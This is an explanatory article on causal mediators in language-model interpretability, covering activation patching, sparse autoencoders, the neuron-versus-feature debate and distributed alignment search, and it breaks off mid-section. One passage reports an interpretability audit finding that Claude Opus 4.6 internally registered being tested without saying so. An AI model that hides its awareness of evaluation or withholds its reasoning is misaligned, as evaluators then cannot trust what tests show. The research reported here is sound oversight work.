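# Causal Mediators in Neural Networks Beyond Neurons and Sparse Features

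## What a causal mediator is and how interventions test one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. With language models, researchers often compare two slightly different prompts that produce different answers and ask which part of the computation carried the difference from input to output. A part that does this is a causal mediator. Researchers test a candidate by changing it while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes.

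A candidate mediator can be a single number, a whole layer, a direction in the space of internal states, or a step in a learned algorithm. The choice matters because an experiment can only support explanations in terms of what it changed. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, organises the field around this choice.

### The parts of a transformer

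Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. A higher logit means a more probable token. The difference between two logits, say for "is" and "are", measures how strongly the model favours one token over the other.

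Each token position has a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that represents the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in, so the stream after any layer is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last position's vector into logits.

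Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many early experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets. The head then writes a weighted mix of information from those positions into the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

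An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and one token position while processing an input, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers in the network's matrices, stay fixed once training ends.

### Measuring an indirect effect

The method for testing mediators predates language models. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland separated direct from indirect effects in epidemiology, and Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) restated the distinction for causal models in general. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug acts on the disease directly through its own chemistry and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

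In a neural network the input plays the part of the drug, the output measure plays the part of the patient's health, and some internal component plays the part of the aspirin. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the changed input, and $m$ the output measure. Let $z'$ be the value that component $z$ takes when the model processes $x'$. The indirect effect of $z$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z')\big)$$

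where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced. The input stays at $x$ throughout, and only the mediator changes. Papers differ on which run they subtract from which. The convention here is always the natural run minus the run with the intervention, and the total effect follows it too: $m(x) - m(x')$.

Suppose we give a model the prompts "The key" and "The keys", and let $m$ be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". If $m$ is 3 on "The key" and −1 on "The keys", the total effect is 3 − (−1) = 4. We then run "The key" again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output on "The keys". If $m$ falls to 1, the head's indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2, half of the total effect.

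The remaining 2 is the effect of changing the input when the head is already in its "keys" state. The direct effect, which acts through the other components, is instead the drop in $m$ when the input changes to "The keys" while the head is held in its "key" state. That drop might be 1 or 3, since the rest of a non-linear network can respond differently depending on the head's state. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change, from $x'$ back to $x$. The total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects only under further assumptions, such as linearity.

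In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models. In their running example, the model follows the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of about 3.1% and "she" at about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They then kept the original prompt, set individual neurons and attention heads to the values those components would have had under the changed prompt, and measured the proportional change in the ratio. Such tests are easier on models than on patients, because a model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions, while nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

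The attention-head experiments used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The heads' individual effects also added up to roughly their joint effect. On the sentences about professions, however, changing every neuron in GPT-2 small together gave an effect of 112.3, while the neurons' individual effects summed to only 4.0. Ranking neurons one by one would therefore have missed nearly all of their combined effect. The choice of mediator already affected the findings in the paper that popularised the method.

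### Activation patching in practice

The overwriting step usually goes by the name of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it, though some papers reserve one or another of these for a particular variant. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a compact example in three runs:

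1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", answers "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. It processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. It processes the Colosseum prompt again, with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough to cause that behaviour in the new context. A study would repeat the third run over many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

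An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Researchers usually take it to mean that the information may have travelled by another route. But several groups have found that when an experimenter intervenes on one attention head, other heads can compensate, so a part that matters in the normal run can seem to have no effect.

The result also depends on the replacement value. A value from a closely matched prompt, such as "The keys" for "The key", isolates the components that respond to that one contrast but misses others that the task needs. Experimenters can also set a component to zero, set it to its average over many inputs, or add random noise. These cruder changes show whether the component matters at all, but they also pick out components that aren't specific to the task. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it may make the model worse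 at choosing between "is" and "are" after "dog", but studying it wouldn't explain how the model handles grammatical agreement in general. Setting a neuron to zero can also give the rest of the network an input unlike any it received in training, because the neuron's default value may be far from zero.

### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

An indirect effect measures how much a component influences the output, but not what information the component carries. An attention head that mediates half the effect of swapping "key" for "keys" might carry grammatical number or the presence of a final "s". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers specify a small causal model whose variables have stated meanings, then test whether the network behaves like it under intervention. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching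 effects.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small example. The input is two pairs of binary digits, and the task is to tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal digits or both contain unequal digits. The simple model has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ and $B_2$. $B_1$ is 1 if the digits in the first pair are equal and 0 if not, and $B_2$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output is 1 when $B_1 = B_2$.

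A small hand-built network with four neurons in its first hidden layer solves the same task. Two of these neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, so both are zero exactly when the two members of the first pair are equal. The other two do the same for the second pair. Later weights combine the four values into an output that is zero when the pairs are alike and positive when they are not. The hypothesis is that the first two neurons together play the role of $B_1$.

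An interchange intervention tests it. Suppose the base input is 0 0 1 0, for which $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and the answer is "not alike", and the source input is 1 0 1 1, for which $B_1 = 0$. In the simple model, we keep the base input but give $B_1$ its source value. Both variables are now 0, so the predicted answer changes to "alike". In the network, we keep the base input but copy the first two hidden neurons from the source run, which changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The network now holds a difference of 1 for each pair and outputs zero, so its answer changes to "alike", as predicted.

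Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions in which the network's output agrees with the simple model's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar hand-built network for pairs of shapes. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for intervening on each variable alone and 531,441 for intervening on both together. The network agrees with the simple model on all of them, so its IIA is 100%.

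Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on which trials are included. If the base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary task accuracy. Trials in which the copied value equals the old one are nearly as uninformative. A high IIA is therefore informative only when many trials require the output to change.

Variables are harder to locate in networks that learn the task from data than in hand-built ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a trained network no set of neurons corresponded to $B_1$ or $B_2$, but the variables appeared once researchers rotated the activations into new coordinates. This rotation is an alignment map, a function that rewrites activations in new coordinates, some of which hold the variable.

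### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Rotation helps because concepts often don't line up with individual neurons. One neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. The usual response is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and that an activation's position along that direction gives the concept's strength. Much of the field assumes this, but Geiger and colleagues consider it too restrictive to build into the theory and would test it by experiment in each case.

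A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions without any prior hypothesis about which concepts exist. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large number of a model's activations. Given an activation $\mathbf{h}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first line is the encoder, which produces a list $\mathbf{f}$ that usually has many more entries than $\mathbf{h}$ has coordinates. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the list. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ to make $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping nearly all entries of $\mathbf{f}$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary.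 If only entries 12 and 4,050 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the rebuilt activation is twice column 12 plus half of column 4,050 plus the offset $\mathbf{b}_d$. Researchers call these directions sparse features and label each one by reading the inputs that activate it most.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) involves neither interventions nor the language model's output. The resulting dictionary summarises regularities in the activations, and researchers must then use patching to test whether the model uses any given entry. SAEs have had mixed results in these tests.

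### What makes a mediator a good one

The size of the indirect effect is not enough to choose between kinds of unit, as a full layer shows. Everything the model computes from its input has to pass through each layer, so replacing a layer's output at every token position with its output on another prompt makes the model give exactly the answer it gives to that other prompt. In the invented example, patching any layer this way, such as layer 3, 4 or 10, moves the logit difference from 3 to −1, an indirect effect of 4, which equals the total effect. This measurement is correct, but it would be the same however the model handled grammatical number.

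Patching a layer at one token position at a time is more useful because it can show which positions in the prompt carry the relevant information at each layer. It still does not show how the layer encodes that information, or how to change it without altering the other information in the same vector.

Mueller and colleagues therefore judge mediators by four criteria besides influence. Sparsity means using as little of the network as possible. Generality means covering a wide range of inputs. Selectivity means accounting for the behaviour in question and as little else as possible. Faithfulness means staying true to what the original model does. A full layer is faithful and general but neither sparse nor selective. The survey's comparison of the main classes runs along these lines:

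| Class of mediator | Search space | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layers, and whole attention or MLP outputs | One or a few per layer | Quick to test exhaustively; useful for some editing | Too coarse to explain a behaviour |
| Neurons, sets of neurons, attention heads | Finite, but the possible sets grow exponentially | Already part of the model, so no extra training | Often mix unrelated concepts |
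| Directions and subspaces not lined up with neurons | Infinite | Fine-grained and often easier to interpret | Found by training, which may add structure the model lacks |
| Non-linear structures | Infinite | Can express what no flat direction can | Few methods for finding them |

The importance of each criterion depends on the study's goal, and the survey distinguishes three goals. When researchers want to explain a behaviour, all four criteria apply, along with human understandability. If they have no hypothesis, they do best to start from fine-grained directions, such as those from an SAE.

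Researchers can also use a mediator to verify a hypothesis they already have. Suppose they think a model adds two numbers using a separate "carry the one" variable. If changing only that variable turns an answer of 21 into 11, the hypothesis has passed a test. The mediator itself can be less interpretable because the researchers have already proposed what it represents. Faithfulness here means that the output changes as predicted, which interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures. The survey favours multidimensional subspaces for this goal.

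The remaining goal is to find where an ability is located in order to edit it. Performance after the edit matters most here, and a coarse unit such as a layer may be enough.

Of these criteria, faithfulness has established measures but no standard one, and sparsity is becoming a common metric. Few studies test generality, because that takes carefully made examples unlike the ones used in the search. Most studies assume that selectivity follows from the other two, but Mueller and colleagues say this still needs checking. They also doubt that anyone can yet measure understandability reliably.

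The survey claims that there are "almost certainly better causal mediators that have not yet been explored". "Better" here means a better trade-off among the criteria for at least one of the three goals. A new unit could qualify by being much more general at the same sparsity, even if it were no easier to interpret. The claim reflects a judgement that the search has been narrow, with most recent effort going into directions within a single layer. The survey's candidates include features that need several dimensions, non-linear structures, and groups of components that span several layers and do one job together. According to the survey, the multi-layer groups are likely to improve generality, though not necessarily sparsity or understandability. They would then be more useful for testing hypotheses and for editing than for explaining a behaviour from scratch.

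## The case against neurons and sparse features, and the case for keeping them

Researchers are looking for new kinds of mediator because of three objections to neurons and sparse features. The first is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The second is that sparse features depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. The third is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only to reconstruct activations, so the model may not use the features the SAE finds. Evidence supports all three objections, but researchers strongly disputed the one about neurons during 2026.

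### Why neurons seem to mix concepts

A neuron that responds to unrelated concepts is polysemantic. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls how hard the neurons in language models seemed to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale with a maximum of 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

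The standard explanation is superposition. A network may need many more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap. An activation is then a sum

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, $a_j$ is that concept's strength, and $M$ is much larger than the number of neurons. On any one input nearly all the strengths are zero.

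Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It can use the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which are 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the first concept. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each concept is read at half strength. The scheme therefore works well as long as concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so someone who studied that neuron alone would see a mixture of the three.

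On this account, the network has an orderly structure, but neurons are the wrong units for finding it. SAEs were meant to recover the directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ instead.

### What neurons can do without a dictionary

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the wrong neurons. An MLP produces one list of numbers between its two matrices and another after the second matrix. Earlier circuit studies treated the numbers in the second list as neurons. But the MLP applies its non-linear function to each number in the first list separately, which makes each one a distinct step in the computation, while nothing comparable distinguishes the individual numbers in the second list.

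They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The prompts follow four templates, from "The parents" to phrases with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template they scored every unit on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts, kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs. The output measure $m$ was the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

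$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ comes from the full model, $m(C)$ from a run in which every unit outside the circuit is set to its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ from a run in which all units are. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the opposite test, which sets the circuit's units to their average values and leaves the other units unchanged. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same fraction should be 0.

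The baselines were the coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, plus SAE features at the same three places. SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. Neurons from inside the MLP gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP output coordinates did, though SAE features still did slightly better. That advantage depended on scoring units with integrated gradients, which averages the slope of the output measure as a unit moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear ones fitted to the current input and takes a single slope. On the order of 100 neurons were then enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave near-perfect scores on both tests.

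A harder case used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. A single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

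Neurons also have no reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. So the claim that neurons need much larger circuits than sparse features looks wrong, at least on these tasks. But these results don't show that each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that helps the model predict "are" on four templates could do something unrelated on other text, and the 23 neurons in the Dallas case were the ones that made sense to a person. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

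Cammarata disputes polysemanticity itself. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, many neurons that appear to mix meanings began with one and expanded from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing. The second choice matters a great deal, because a broad enough definition of "related" would make any neuron seem to have a single job.

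Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on two prompts that look unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the token "John" on both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The inputs are still mixed, but these results suggest that researchers who labelled neurons only by the text that activates them left out the output, which is the more stable part of the description.

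Another question is how many neurons an explanation would need. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Its sparsity test used a model that sends each token to a few specialised MLPs. Keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen MLPs raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so a full account of any one prediction gets longer as models grow.

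### How a dictionary changes with its size

The complaint about sparse features is that SAEs have not found a model's true features, though some researchers thought a large enough SAE would. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested SAEs against this standard, mostly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries.

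Earlier work had found feature splitting, in which one concept breaks into several dictionary entries as the dictionary grows. A feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had split into three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. If splitting were the only effect of a larger dictionary, it would just describe the same things in finer detail.

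To test whether smaller SAEs miss information that larger ones capture, Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They compared entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Entries similar to ones already in the smaller SAE mostly duplicated information and made its reconstructions worse, unless they replaced the old entries. Entries with no close match tended to improve the reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

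Enlarging an SAE's dictionary also produces entries for combinations of features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six entries and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine entries can have one for every coloured shape and describe the same square with only "blue square". Both describe the input perfectly, but the second scores better on the training objective because it uses fewer active entries. However, its entries don't show that colour and shape vary separately.

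They looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This SAE had 2,304 entries and often split features into readable parts. It split the "Einstein" feature into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE captured only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and it was also trained with a sparsity objective, so the results show that many features can be divided but not that these are the right parts.

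Reconstruction error shrinks slowly as SAEs grow. Increasing the dictionary 128-fold, from 768 entries to 98,304, still left 42% of the smallest SAE's squared error. The remaining error can make the model much worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relied on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda, a co-author of the canonical-units paper, replied that the right curve is hard to find.

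Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for steering or classification, where researchers can choose a size by measuring performance. It is less satisfying for explanation, because two researchers with different dictionaries could give different accounts of the same computation without either making a mistake.

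### Trained dictionaries against random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's apparent success comes from learning the right directions. They began with artificial data built from known directions. Each activation had 100 coordinates and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with exactly 3,200 entries.

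When every direction was equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions far more common than others, as they are in real models. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common directions. All four nevertheless explained about 71% of the variance.

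The true features of a real model are unknown, so for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another kept its encoder fixed at random values, so training could change only each entry's activation threshold and decoder direction. A third let training change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

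The third version came close to normal SAEs on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normal SAEs, and its features scored 0.88 against 0.90 on automated interpretability. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others alone, it matched or beat the fully trained SAE. These results are less damaging than they seem, because the third version still had plenty of room to learn. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction rotate by about 37°, so one that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

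The fully fixed versions are the fairer test, and they show that training clearly helped. With random decoder directions, explained variance dropped to 58% and the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. But when the researchers picked the single best entry for detecting a concept such as sentiment, the random directions did as well as the trained ones, with both scoring 0.70. The dictionary has more than 70,000 entries, so some will track almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual tests. The criticism applies most to studies that report a good score without comparing it to a random dictionary's score.

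### Whether a sparse feature is a cause

Because SAE training ignores the model's output, later layers may not use a given feature. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations and checking whether the model's text moves towards the concept. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared SAEs with simpler methods on steering and on detecting concepts. Prompting worked best for steering, and SAEs did poorly on both tasks. Several of the methods that beat SAEs learn from labelled examples of the concept, which SAEs never receive, so part of their advantage is extra information. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering when researchers select the right features.

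Labels can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that ordinary neurons, with no extra training, steer about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Deleting a feature is a more direct test of whether the model relies on it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for features tied to one vocabulary item, because deleting one has an obvious expected effect, a drop in that token's logit. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and compared the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength. The drop was significant in 178 of 208 layer tests, across five models and several families of SAE.

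The chosen features were directions close to a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. Gemma-2 models use the same vectors to compute logits at the output, so removing such a direction should lower that token's logit almost automatically. To check whether this explained the effect, Cho and colleagues compared the features with other directions equally close to token embeddings. The effect remained in eight of nine settings.

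The measured effects are small for features described as "necessary." Over half the features represented ordinary nouns, and deleting one lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average. Deleting a digit feature had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.522.

How much deleting a token's feature mattered also depended on the SAE, even for the same language model. On Gemma-3-1B, deletion had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Google's GemmaScope SAEs, but in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs trained by other researchers. After deletion, the token kept roughly its old rank at that layer 91% of the time with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. The figure was 96–98% for LlamaScope SAEs, but those are for different language models, so the SAEs may not be the reason for that gap.

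In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found larger effects using a more favourable test. They used the model's weights to find features that promote or recognise a coherent set of tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 met their thresholds. In 88–100% of pairs, deleting one of these features changed the logit of its top token more than deleting a matched feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with at most 0.13 for the matched features. But they measured each feature on the prompt that activated it most, where its effect can be large even if it is usually very small. Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active.

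Features outside that quarter may still affect the model's computation. Liu and Deng point out that a feature might change which positions later attention heads attend to without making any particular word more likely. A test that measures only one token's logit could easily miss that effect.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Sparse features remain useful for discovery, because an SAE needs no prior hypothesis. Early SAEs learned features for DNA sequences and legal language, and a larger one had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. An SAE trained on a layer of GPT-2 learned a feature for "make sure", which few researchers would have thought to test for. Mueller and colleagues add that features from a well-trained SAE are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

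Even the handicapped SAEs used as random baselines produced features with readable labels, such as measurements, deadlines and kindness. A readable label is therefore limited evidence on its own, and researchers also need to intervene on the feature and compare the effect with that of features from other dictionaries or random directions.

SAEs now have competition even at open-ended discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

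Anthropic did much of the early work on SAEs, and its priorities have changed too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team mainly used to aim to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include investigating misbehaviour and catching reasoning that models don't write down. These reasons are about urgency and don't settle whether sparse features are good units.

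### Faults a better objective could fix

Some of these problems come from how researchers train SAEs. The "blue square" entry exists because SAEs are trained to use fewer entries. Rare features go missing because common ones do more to reduce reconstruction error. On artificial data, a different way of enforcing sparsity raised feature recovery from almost nothing to 99.9%, at least when all features were equally common. Researchers also choose whether training takes the model's output into account. In 2024 Dan Braun and colleagues proposed training SAEs to preserve that output, which favours features that affect it. None of this guarantees a unique dictionary, but it makes the failures of current SAEs weak evidence against sparse features in general.

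Other problems would remain under any training objective, because they come from the assumption that a concept is one direction with a strength. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features whose combined activity on the names of weekdays forms a cycle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single dictionary entry can represent the day of the week, and the dictionary has to use several. Feature splitting can therefore be a side effect of training or a sign that the concept has more than one dimension, and we can't tell which by counting the resulting features.

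Work from 2026 has made it much harder to dismiss neurons as uninterpretable mixtures, but a single neuron can't represent the day of the week either, because each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A group of neurons can, but then the unit is the group, and an explanation has to include how its neurons work together.

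## Linear subspaces as variables

A subspace generalizes a group of neurons. It is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin of activation space, and it can lie at any angle to the neuron axes. Researchers who use a subspace as a mediator treat it as a variable whose value is an activation's position within the subspace. These values may lie on a curve, as those for the days of the week do, but the subspace containing the curve is flat.

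### A variable that no neuron holds

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as

$$\mathbf{h} = \left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Later layers can recover both numbers, since $a = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Let the base input have $a = b = 0$, which gives the activation $(0, 0)$, and let the source input have $a = b = 1$, which gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. Three different patches from source to base have these results:

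| Patch | New activation | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$ | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the source has position 1 along the diagonal and the base has position 0, so the patch adds one unit of the diagonal direction to the base. This is the only patch that changes $a$ without changing $b$. Both neurons depend on both numbers, but patching neuron 2 alone has no effect here because $a$ equals $b$ in both inputs. A researcher who patched only single neurons would therefore wrongly conclude that neuron 1 carries both numbers and neuron 2 carries neither.

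For a subspace of any dimension, let the columns of a matrix $P$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The patch is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + PP^\top(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ are the base and source activations. Everything at right angles to the subspace keeps its base value. If the columns of $P$ lie along neuron axes, this is ordinary patching of a set of neurons, so a set of neurons is a special case of a subspace. The product $PP^\top$ is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes within the subspace. A successful patch is therefore evidence about the whole plane, say, and not about any particular pair of axes in it.

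A direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually stands for one value, such as "Tuesday", while every input has a position in a subspace, and one subspace can represent all seven days. Dictionary directions also overlap, whereas researchers usually require subspaces for different variables to be perpendicular, so patching one leaves the positions in the others unchanged. This requirement limits how many variables can fit, since GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has space for at most 768 perpendicular directions.

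### Distributed alignment search

Researchers don't know in advance which rotation will separate the variables in a real model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the rotation from examples. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls DAS a "what-then-where" method because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network.

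Indirect object identification is a common test case. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

The causal model for DAS can therefore have one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name, and output the name in the other position. The training data are pairs of prompts. If the sentence above is the base, the source can be the same sentence with "John and Mary" in the opening clause. The repeated name is second in the base and first in the source. If we keep the base input but give the variable its source value, the causal model outputs the name in second position, "John". DAS then trains as follows:

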